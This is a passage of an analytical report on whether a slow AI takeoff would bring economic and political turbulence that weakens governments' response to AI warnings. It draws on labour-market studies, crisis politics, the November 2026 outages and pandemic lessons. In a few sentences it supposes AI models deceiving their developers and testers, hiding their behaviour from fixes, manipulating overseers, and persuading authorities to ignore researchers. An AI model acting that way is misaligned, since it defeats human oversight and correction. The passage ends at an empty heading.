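Kokotajlo also points to history. By 1700 European states directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, yet world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. One critic answered that growth was already fast by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, and even the earlier rate was high for its time. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

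His objection weakens the case for using economic growth as a gauge more than it weakens the premise that disruption comes first. In several of his scenarios, the disruption comes first but does not show up in economic output. Persuasive AI might ruin the public's ability to reason together about anything, including AI. Superpowers might keep their best systems to themselves in a kind of cold war. Other scenarios would be quiet. An AI that only had to persuade the authorities to go on ignoring a small group of worried researchers would cause no turbulence to distract people, but it would give no warning either.

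New technologies can also disrupt an economy before they expand it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, summarizing research on technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, note that firms must undergo costly restructuring to use them, so output, productivity and employment may fall at first. The early disruption from a slow takeoff could therefore look like a slump.

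### A slow takeoff that looks fast

Even if AI adds steadily to output, the statistics may show little until late. Suppose human work produces a constant amount, AI can substitute for it perfectly, and AI output triples every year.

| Years before the first one-year doubling | AI output as a share of human output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% |
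| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

AI improves at the same pace throughout, but four years before the one-year doubling begins it adds almost nothing to total output. Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output carries it past 2, so this takeoff only just counts as slow on Christiano's test. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. Total output has then grown by only about 50 percent over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as sudden.

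Christiano, who offered a version of this sum, has raised his probability of a sudden takeoff, on his own definition, from about 30 percent to between 40 and 50. Almost all of that is for scenarios close to the boundary between slow and sudden, and he puts less than 10 percent on an abrupt leap of the kind Yudkowsky describes. He also thinks the sum overstates the speed, because people and AI produce more working together than they would separately. The growth column matters less for turbulence than the one beside it. When AI produces 4 percent as much as all human workers, growth would still be about what a fast-developing country achieves in a good year. But AI's output wouldn't be spread evenly, and some occupations would be in serious trouble.

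A gradual takeoff also needs time, which short timelines may not allow. If output doubled during 2029, the takeoff would be gradual by Christiano's test only if output had also doubled over 2025 to 2028. If it grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two years. People who expect superhuman AI before 2030 therefore mostly expect a takeoff that is sudden by this measure. Disruption is more likely to come first if timelines are long.

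### What has happened to jobs so far

The most closely watched evidence comes from a series of studies by Stanford economists. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

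According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. The 19 percent gap compares the two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners and did not cut their pay. The Greek news site Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* gives the comparable gap for July 2025 as 15 percent, so it has widened by about four points in a year. Other figures for 2025 differ because they use different methods. For example, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* had 16 percent, after allowing for shocks to individual firms.

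Fortune (2026) lists several other explanations from critics. Economists at Google pointed to interest rates, others to overhiring by technology companies or distortions from remote work, and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo to a labour market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek report on the revised study, the pattern survives when the Stanford economists leave out technology firms and computing jobs and when they allow for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

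Other doubts are harder to remove. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gaps in ADP's data are larger than those in national surveys. InfoCom reports that the economists regard their results as descriptive and do not claim to know how much of the divergence AI caused. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This makes explanations specific to the United States or to ADP's customers less likely. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so AI is a slightly awkward explanation for a decline that began that year. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

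Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. They used the US government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking raised the rate by almost two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

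Both results could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment, so Fairlie and Wu's measure would miss that setback. A household survey also reaches far fewer recent graduates than a payroll database does, so a modest rise in their unemployment might not be statistically significant. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where work can be done remotely. That doesn't settle much, because most jobs that can be done from home are computer jobs, where AI is also strongest.

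Workers report little displacement. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from YouGov. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 percent had taken a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The 3 percent who reported losing a job are fewer than 40 people, and workers often don't know why an employer let them go. A survey like this also can't count people who were never hired, the group the Stanford economists worry about. Still, if AI had already put large numbers of people out of work, the figure should be well above 3 percent.

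In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Fairlie and Wu report that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has since said he had expected more job displacement by now than has occurred.

### Use, building and local resistance

People started using AI at work much faster than it changed their employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of American adults reported using a language model at work by the middle of 2025. That figure includes occasional users and doesn't show whether firms have reorganised around AI, which is where Davidson expects the delay. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which workplace use was wide enough for effects on graduates to be detectable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further and says that until December 2025 AI was not good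 enough to do the jobs firms were cutting, and that firms used it as an excuse. He has money in the industry, but his claim would explain why the 2025 figures are so ambiguous.

Building data centres has disturbed politics more visibly than using AI in offices has. Cunningham and colleagues counted 85 billion dollars of American projects cancelled over three years, which gives some idea of the scale of investment, since it includes only the projects that failed. AI can cause conflict before it does much work, because residents object to a data centre long before the systems inside it take any jobs. But not all of that conflict is about AI. People near a site may worry about electricity bills, water, noise or land, and they might fight a warehouse or a power station just as hard.

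### How well the order fits

The largest effects that the premise describes have not appeared so far. World output has not begun the kind of doubling Christiano had in mind, and there is no sign of mass unemployment. The 2025 update of Davidson's model predicted mass layoffs in some industries during 2026. Payroll data up to June instead show a hiring squeeze on one age group, which matters to the people in it but is too small to show up in the national totals. Local fights over data centres and intense competition among developers have appeared. How that competition affects developers' response to warnings is a separate question.

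This might only be the usual delay. Firms tend to cut hiring before they cut staff, and the gap for young workers is still widening, so the Stanford data could be the early part of a much larger shock. In that case, the disruption is coming in roughly the order the premise requires. But AI's abilities may instead be well ahead of its use, as Davidson expects, and stay ahead. The most dangerous systems might then arrive before most people's working lives have changed much. The two possibilities look much the same in 2026. Which one turns out to be right depends mostly on how soon the dangerous systems come. Ten more years would give the shock time to arrive first, but two or three might not.

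Job losses are also an incomplete measure of turbulence if, as Jedlička suggests, people react to what they expect from AI. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried publicly that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, and Fairlie and Wu then found no spike in their unemployment. Such fears can shape politics whether or not the job losses follow.

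## Do job losses and economic shocks make governments less able to act?

AI has not yet destroyed enough jobs to show how governments would cope, so the evidence has to come from other shocks. Economists have studied how banking crises, Chinese imports and industrial robots affected politics, mostly by measuring how people voted. Few also checked the second premise, that governments do less after such shocks.

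### Governments after a financial crisis

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, compared the five years before a financial crisis with the five years after it, using a list of crises in 70 countries. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote was more than 6 points lower, against an average of 56 percent, and the opposition's share was 8 points higher, against an average of 37. A government that started with those averages would see its lead shrink from 19 points to less than 5. They counted whichever government held office after the crisis, so the results reflect the weakness of replacement governments as well as voters throwing out the people in charge when the banks failed.

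The chance that two randomly chosen members of the governing coalition belonged to different parties also rose, by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 20 percent. In surveys of about 250,000 people in 60 countries, the share who placed themselves at the far left or far right usually grew after a crisis. The evidence that parties moved further apart in ideology was statistically weaker.

Mian and colleagues then checked whether weaker governments passed fewer reforms, using an International Monetary Fund database that scores seven kinds of financial policy from 0 (tightly controlled) to 1 (fully liberalised). After a crisis, the scores typically moved by much less than 0.1. For comparison, adopting the first Basel accord, an international standard for bank capital, would move the banking supervision score by about 0.33.

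That average is consistent with gridlock, but it could also come from some countries tightening their rules while others loosened them. Mian and colleagues therefore also counted large changes in either direction, which happen in about 4 percent of years. These estimates were too noisy to rule out either a sizeable increase after a crisis or no change. Weaker coalitions did go with fewer large reforms, though the correlation can't show that the weakness was the cause. Mian and colleagues fairly call this part of their evidence "less clear-cut". Their evidence that crises weaken governments is strong, but their evidence that weakened governments do less is only suggestive.

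*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers fewer countries over a much longer period, with 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After banking crises since the Second World War, governments' vote share fell by 4.4 points from an average of 50 percent, and the opposition's rose by 3.5 points from an average of 47 percent. The typical government went from about three points ahead of the opposition to about five points behind. Parliaments also gained about one party. Before the war, crises had no clear effect on any of these measures.

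Far-right parties gained votes after crises both before and after the war. Their average vote share rose from about 6 percent in the five years before a crisis to about 10 percent in the five years after, while the far left made no comparable gain. The combined number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to just under 3.

Funke and colleagues also found that, in the years after a crisis, each percentage point lost from the government's vote share was associated with about 0.022 more major government crises a year, meaning situations that threatened to bring the regime down. For the average fall of 4.4 points, that is roughly one extra government crisis a decade, which is a problem for the government but well short of paralysis.

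### Not every slump does this

Ordinary recessions had little effect in their data. Funke and colleagues separately examined "non-financial macro disasters", recessions deeper than the average financial one but without a banking crash. The table gives their estimates for the period since 1950, as approximate percentage changes from the economy's last peak.

| Four years after the peak | Financial recession | Ordinary recession | Deep non-financial slump |
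|---|---|---|---|
| Government's vote share | −4% | 0% | +3% |
| Far-right vote share | +28% | +7% | +5% |
| Street protests, relative to trend | +29% | 0% | +4% |

In deep slumps without a banking crash, voters rallied behind the government. There are few such slumps, so the estimates are imprecise. By the fifth year, the far-right figure for them had jumped to 29 percent, with a very wide margin of error. Still, the size of the economic loss doesn't seem to drive the political damage.

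Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see an oil shock or a natural disaster as excusable but blame a banking crash on policy failure and favouritism. They add that bailouts are very unpopular and that a crash may set creditors against debtors more bitterly than other slumps do. They did not test these explanations. If the first explanation is right, the political effect of AI job losses will depend on whom people hold responsible. Layoffs caused by the decisions of a few very rich companies, whose data centres a government has welcomed, look more like a banking crash than an oil shock.

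Ten years after a crisis, almost every measure of the damage was back to its pre-crisis level, and the rise in the far-right vote was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year. If the most dangerous systems arrive in the 2040s, governments may therefore have time to recover first. But if takeoff lasts only three years, Davidson's median estimate, governments would be at their weakest for most of it.

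### Imports and robots

After a recession, many of the people who lost their jobs find similar ones. Import competition and automation can permanently remove a kind of job from a place, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied the surge of Chinese imports into the United States. They split the country into commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, and calculated how much Chinese competition had grown in the industries that employed each zone's workers at the start of the period. They counted only the growth that came from China's rising capacity to export. This excluded changes in American demand, which could have affected both imports and votes, and so made it more plausible that the imports caused the political change.

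Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The gains went to the most conservative Republicans, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Campaign contributions from left-wing donors grew by about 35 percent more in the more exposed district, and those from right-wing donors by about 23 percent more. Contributions from moderate donors showed no clear difference. Districts with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

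Several of these estimates only just reach statistical significance, and Autor and colleagues describe the evidence as "strong though not definitive".

Chinese competition had done most of its damage by 2008, but the Republican gains first appeared in the 2010 election and were still there in 2016. A shock from AI might likewise weaken governments a few years after the job losses, when the employment figures have already stopped getting worse. The lasting Republican gains also differ from the political effects of financial crises, which fade over ten years. One likely reason is that banks recover and lend again, while a town that loses its furniture factories may never get them back.

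The study compares places that were hit harder with places that were hit less, so we cannot tell from it how much more divided the country as a whole became. Electing more Republicans also doesn't necessarily make Congress less able to act, since it could give one party a majority large enough to govern alone. Legislators did respond to the shock. Voters blamed trade, and the two parties moved in the same direction on it. Autor and colleagues cite work by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that import competition made members of Congress more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was the same in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats and about twice as large in competitive ones.

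Robots had a similar effect on voters in Europe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A worker's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots, because someone who lost a car factory job to a robot may now drive a delivery van. So they estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots came, based on the person's characteristics and the local labour market at the time. They then measured exposure by combining those estimates with how easily machines could do the jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

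According to Bocconi University, where the three economists work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. Average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5 percent. The relationship held after the economists controlled for attitudes to immigration and other known influences on radical-right voting. More exposed people were also less satisfied with the government and with democracy.

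*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, adds that exposed people felt less able to influence politics. They did not turn to left-wing parties, even though other studies find that workers at risk from automation want more redistribution. If anything, mainstream left parties lost votes. Some people hurt by AI might therefore withdraw from politics, and others might vote against the system. Neither group would put much pressure on a government to heed a warning.

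### Does worry about jobs push out worry about distant dangers?

Even a stable government can fail to act on a warning if its voters have stopped thinking about the danger. Climate change provides the best evidence on whether voters do stop, because it is a slow, serious risk that people were already worried about when other shocks arrived.

The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen studied Americans around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. When unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched Google less often for "global warming" and more often for "unemployment". In national surveys, higher state unemployment was associated with less belief that global warming was happening and less support for American measures against it. In California, people in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to name the environment as the most important policy issue.

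Darrick Evensen and colleagues got a different result in Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic. They surveyed the same group of nearly 1,900 people in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than Covid.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Web searches and rankings of the most important issue reflect attention, which is limited. Someone can be as worried about the climate as ever and not look it up for months. Matthew Sisco and colleagues later measured attention and worry separately during the pandemic and found that attention to climate change fell but worry did not.

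That doesn't explain everything, since Kahn and Kotchen found less belief in climate change as well as less attention to it. The shocks were also different. Americans in 2009 were losing their jobs, and measures against climate change threatened further job losses. In June 2020 the British government was paying the wages of millions of people who could not work, so many survey respondents had not yet felt the economic damage. Concern about climate change had also had another decade to become settled.

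Losing the public's attention may be enough to undermine a warning about AI. Politicians tend to act on what voters are currently demanding. If people tell pollsters they are very worried about losing control of AI but spend their time arguing about unemployment benefit, they put little pressure on anyone to act against a dangerous system.

### When the same technology causes both

In all these climate studies, the shock came from something unrelated to carbon emissions, such as a bank failure or a virus, and the obvious cure for a recession, more economic activity, tended to increase emissions. AI, by contrast, would cause both the job losses and the danger. Someone who had lost a job to AI could worry about both at once, since slowing AI down might help with both, and would already be inclined to believe a report that a new model had deceived its developer. This is the best reason to doubt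 that turbulence must crowd out warnings, and American trade policy gives it some support, because both parties moved against imports when voters blamed them for job losses.

It depends, though, on people blaming AI. *We Were the Robots* cites Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik's finding that people want protection from foreign trade even when technology or falling demand caused the job losses. It also describes an experiment by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, in which people choosing whom a company should lay off dismissed more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. So even people who know that a machine took the jobs may direct their anger at foreigners. The cause will often be less obvious with AI than in that experiment, since economists still disagree about how much of the hiring gap among young Americans is due to it.

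Misplaced blame for job losses would do particular harm if a warning about AI called for an agreement between rival states. Anelli and colleagues found that districts more exposed to robots shifted towards nationalist parties, which appeal to voters partly by promising to take back control from forces such as world trade. Governments that depended on those voters would find it hard to sign such an agreement. They might find it easier to act on a warning that called only for domestic rules.

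Even if people blame AI, they may ask for measures that have little to do with the danger. Some nationalist and radical-right parties have proposed taxing companies that adopt robots. A similar tax on firms that replace office staff with AI might slow job losses, and would shrink developers' market and leave them less money for research. But it would do nothing directly about a system that had misbehaved in a laboratory before any customer used it, and it would not stop the developer from training its next model.

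Opposition to data centres addresses the danger more directly, because it can delay the training of new systems. But a campaign about water or electricity bills can end with a lower tariff or the data centre moving to the next county, and the developer still gets its computers. Anger about AI would help governments act on a warning mainly if someone had already drafted a measure against the danger itself that the public could support.

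Governments could also try to prevent the anger. Italo Colantone, one of the three economists who studied the robots, told Bocconi University that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas the firms that adopt robots are successful and so in principle produce the money to compensate those who lose out. The same should be true of AI if it raises output as much as its developers expect. But voters have to believe they will be compensated, and according to *We Were the Robots*, such promises have become less credible since the financial crisis because governments have had less money to spend. Voters would probably be easier to persuade if a compensation scheme were already paying out when the large layoffs began.

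## Do overloaded institutions miss or mishandle warnings?

Ministers, legislators and senior officials also have limited attention. A warning about AI must compete for it even when the government is secure and voters are worried.

### Only so many issues at a time

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments can handle many issues at once as long as specialists deal with them, since each agency or legislative committee looks after its own field. Major policy changes usually need the top leaders, who can deal with only a few issues at a time.

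In most years since the Second World War, most categories of American federal spending have barely changed, but a few have jumped or collapsed by far more than a bell curve would predict. Jones and Baumgartner argue that this happens because leaders neglect a slowly worsening problem until they can no longer ignore it, then make up for the neglect all at once. Rules that require many people to agree add to the delay by blocking small corrections.

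A slow takeoff would add to the issues waiting for leaders' decisions. Layoffs, electricity prices, cyberattacks and chip exports might all need decisions in the same month that a laboratory reports that a model deceived its testers. Specialists could study the report, but they couldn't pass a law or negotiate a treaty. After AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, one campaigner complained that the French press had covered a ban on social media for under-15s instead.

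Ignored warnings can build up until institutions act, and the response can be larger than any one warning would have prompted. But it may come late, and the event that triggers the response will shape it. If that event is a cyberattack, for example, legislators will probably write rules about cyberattacks.

### Falling back on habit

*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, reviews research on how people, groups and organisations behave under threat. They proposed that an organisation under threat takes in less information from fewer sources, passes control up to a few people at the top, and then falls back on whatever it has practised most. They thought this could help if the threat resembled an earlier one, because the familiar response might still work, but would do harm if the situation was new.

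Developers are used to handling misbehaving software by fixing the fault and releasing the next version. This is a poor response to a model that hid its behaviour, because the fix may only train it to hide better.

The evidence for threat rigidity is mixed. *Group Decision Making under Threat* (Gladstein and Reilly, 1985) tested the idea on teams of business students in a management simulation. Threatened teams used less information, but they did not centralise control. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who face a sure loss often prefer to gamble, so a threatened organisation might instead become reckless. Later studies of companies have found both rigidity and recklessness. The claim that threatened groups use less information is better supported than the claim that they centralise control, but students and companies are only a rough guide to how a cabinet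 would handle a new kind of danger.

### Picking out the alarm that matters

In a hypothetical example, a security agency can investigate five events a month in depth and always picks the five that look most alarming. One event each month matters, and it looks more alarming than nine in ten of the others. The agency will investigate it unless five or more of the others happen to look even more alarming.

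| Alarming events in the month | Chance that the agency investigates the one that matters |
|---|---|
| 10 | over 99% |
| 25 | 91% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |

The agency copes well at first and then fails quite abruptly, although its staff are as good as ever. At 100 events a month, doubling its capacity from five investigations to ten raises its chance of catching the event that matters only to about 46 percent. A better test helps much more. If that event looked worse than 99 in 100 of the others, five investigations would catch it more than 99 percent of the time.

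Frequent alarms also wear people out. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths, even though people's own lives were at stake and the warnings included clear instructions.

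Even accurate alarms about AI can make people respond less to later ones if little harm follows. The campaigner who complained about the French press was emailing journalists about the Hugging Face attack, but admitted to having barely reacted to it because something like it had seemed so likely. Another participant in the same discussion thought an event only counts as a warning shot if it is scary compared with the previous ones. If most people judge that way, each incident makes it harder for the next to count as a warning.

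### The outages of November 2026

The American computer failures of November 2026 give some idea of how a warning of an AI catastrophe might get lost, though none of them was such a warning. That spring, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*, 35 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in May. They feared that AI would find flaws faster than organisations could fix them, especially where systems were old and staff were scarce. In June the National Security Agency (NSA) and allied intelligence services urged organisations to install fixes faster.

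Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email failed, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for nearly five hours, and JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the NSA had technical trouble. On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the government's Super Intelligence Task Force. They warned that AI was finding and exploiting weaknesses faster than many organisations could respond, and that installing fixes could take weeks or months (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They cited four developments, including unauthorised AI agents in bank customers' accounts, but none of that week's outages.

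Clayton spent part of the next day telling a House committee that the outages were not an attack. Lonsdorf (2026) reported in *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages* that the outages dominated the committee's annual hearing on threats to national security. Members also questioned Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, about immigration arrests and a flight he had taken to a football game while travellers were still stranded.

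The explanations for the outages kept changing.

| Date | Who gave it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Mullin | AI may be overwhelming older programs |
| 17 November | Mullin | New technology on top of very old computers |
| 18 November | Clayton | Separate faults during maintenance and technical changes |
| 18 November | Bank and NSA sources, reportedly | Too many urgent fixes at once for flaws found by AI |
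| About two weeks later | L3Harris, the aviation agency's contractor | Incompatible routers, for the halt to flights |

Mullin's first explanation came from one unnamed person in the industry, and Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence for it. The account from the banks and the NSA is also second-hand. Tangermann (2026) took it from a *Washington Sun* report for *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. His headline blames AI directly, but in the text he blames hurried updates. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*) that she was fairly confident the push to fix flaws was the main cause, but Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 said nothing on the public record pointed to rushed fixes (The Straits Times, *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages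 roil public trust*). The halt to flights, the most disruptive failure, followed the replacement of an old copper line, which suggests that rushed fixes explain at most some of the outages.

If faster fixes do explain some of the outages, the agencies that asked for them helped cause failures that many people took for an attack. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a poll of 1,050 likely voters, found that 46 percent believed the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28 percent thought they were a coincidence and 26 percent were unsure. Some shoppers stocked up on food, water and batteries, and some viral posts blamed a foreign or even extraterrestrial government.

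Meanwhile, banks and financial firms reported attacks on their suppliers, although those attacks had not caused the outages. Al-Aqidi writes in *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* that the FBI was reportedly investigating an apparent breach of a national police database, and that the White House fired Cairncross in the same period. According to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, the federal agency that helps industry protect infrastructure had lost staff and had been without a Senate-confirmed head since early 2025.

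The press still reported the senators' letter alongside the outages, and another senator, Mark Warner, used the outages to draw attention to the flaws AI was finding. But the confusion about causes mattered, because anyone who wanted to use the outages to argue for new rules on AI first had to show that AI had played a part in them. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argued that hasty blame was pushing policymakers towards heavy-handed regulation, and that AI had probably prevented worse failures by finding the flaws first.

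### What the pandemic suggests

People expect a slow AI takeoff to let society learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these opportunities and most institutions had wasted them. Official inquiries have since examined much of what she described.

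She pointed out that governments had dealt with SARS, a related virus, in 2003 but failed to apply its lessons to Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2024 report on preparedness largely supports her, since it found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. But Taiwan and Hong Kong, which SARS had hit hard, reacted quickly in early 2020. South Korea had changed its rules after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, so that it could approve tests faster. Institutions did learn, but mostly where the earlier outbreak had hurt them. Likewise, an AI company may learn from a scandal caused by its own model while its rivals don't.

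Krakovna wrote that Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing for Covid-19, and that most did not use it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up by the World Health Organization, agreed in 2021 and called February 2020 "a lost month". In 2025 the British Covid inquiry cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. The inquiry had already found that planning for a no-deal Brexit took people and money away from pandemic planning, the kind of crowding out that Jones and Baumgartner's theory predicts.

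On consensus, she recalled that people were still calling the virus "overblown" in March 2020, when dismissing it looked prudent and calling for early action looked like panic. She expected the same with AI, because people can keep saying that each new advance isn't real AI. The British inquiry found a related problem in the planning before the pandemic, when ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge it. This counts slightly against threat rigidity as the explanation, because organisations can narrow their information without any threat.

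Krakovna hoped that rapid change would replace incompetent institutions with better ones. But she feared "an increasingly chaotic world where institutions fail to adapt" and nothing better replaces them in time. She concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. She described her post as fairly speculative. Her fear of chaos is a conjecture, because the pandemic mostly shows how institutions handled a single overwhelming problem.

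In a later note she stood by the comparison but reported some improvement. She believed governments had generally acted faster against the Omicron variant than against the original virus, which gave her hope that institutions get better with practice. She also listed failures, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant and travel bans that came after Omicron was already spreading locally. The British inquiry's findings suggest that practice may help, but that institutions need several rounds of it. The inquiry found that the government repeated its early mistakes in the autumn of 2020, and that Omicron would have been disastrous if it had been as severe as earlier variants.

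This still supports the continuity argument somewhat, since a slow takeoff would give institutions more rounds than a sudden one. But Krakovna cautioned that the improvement might apply only to warnings like those the institutions had seen before. Omicron was another variant of the same virus, whereas a model that manipulates its overseers would be a different kind of problem from one that leaks customers' data, even if both came from the same company.

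### Was the pandemic more like a sudden takeoff?

One reader replied that the pandemic looked more like a sudden takeoff, because a virus that had been irrelevant to almost everyone spread across the world within months. In a slow takeoff, AI would do a lot of visible work for years beforehand. Another answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had come first and that experts had long warned of something worse. Krakovna partly agreed with both. She thought the response in 2020 was a guide to a takeoff lasting months, and the level of readiness before the pandemic was a guide to a slow one.

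Her way of dividing the evidence is better, and it makes the comparison less comforting. Governments acted within about two months in early 2020, as a third commenter pointed out, and that would be fast enough if AI gave them years. But they were reacting to full hospitals. The same commenter noted that AI might never produce such a clear crisis, and that the hope with AI is to prevent dangerous systems from existing at all. The closest equivalent for a pandemic is what governments did before 2020, and many of them did worst in that period, even though they had years and the measures were often cheap.

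The commenter also argued that the underlying causes of misalignment would change little as systems improved, so people could learn from weak systems. If true, this would be an advantage over a new virus. But the commenter accepted that governments had also failed at familiar problems, so even a perfect understanding of the danger wouldn't guarantee a good response.

Krakovna doubted that visible economic effects would produce agreement. She thought that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would take the risks more seriously, and others would say that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

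*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later forum post, looks back over the whole pandemic and draws a calmer lesson. It argues that the middling outcome usually happens, so people should expect partial solutions, a great deal of misinformation and a debate that becomes politicised as soon as AI affects real politics. This is a reasonable forecast of the politics but, as one reader objected, a middling response might still end in extinction. The middling response to Covid left most people alive because the disease killed only a small share of those it infected.

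### Can a divided public still hear a warning?

The 2026 essay that used Sputnik to show how a shock can move institutions also questioned whether one still could. Political groups now get their news through different algorithms, so one group may dismiss an event that alarms another. AI advances from month to month, so each step looks to a casual reader much like the last. People also fear very different things from AI, from human extinction to the loss of creative work, so separate warnings may confuse them rather than unite them. The essay raised the possibility that the moment had already passed, with events such as the first lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots.

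The third reason seems the strongest, because it would hold even if everyone got the same news. The first is weaker than it looks. Sputnik changed policy within a year, even though people disagreed about that warning too. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, for example, dismissed it as a lump of iron that almost anyone could launch. Americans also agree about AI more than the essay suggests. In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 73 percent were concerned that future systems could threaten humanity's existence, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping development to understand the risks better. In the week after the outages, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65 percent were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks.

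Those polls show a shared worry, but a warning also depends on people roughly agreeing about what happened. Voters in the Rasmussen poll had all lived through the same week, yet they split three ways on whether anyone had attacked the country. A laboratory incident that nobody outside the company saw would be even easier to dispute.

Distrust of officials is part of the reason. Al-Aqidi cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 59 percent of Americans said they could trust the federal government only sometimes and 17 percent said never. People who don't believe the government when it says there was no attack may not believe it when it says an AI system is dangerous. But governments also give false reassurance, as some did in February 2020, and then distrust can lead people to keep taking a warning seriously. People who distrust both the government and the developer would be more likely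 to believe a warning about AI if they could check the evidence through someone else.

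## Does racing stop companies and states from heeding a warning?

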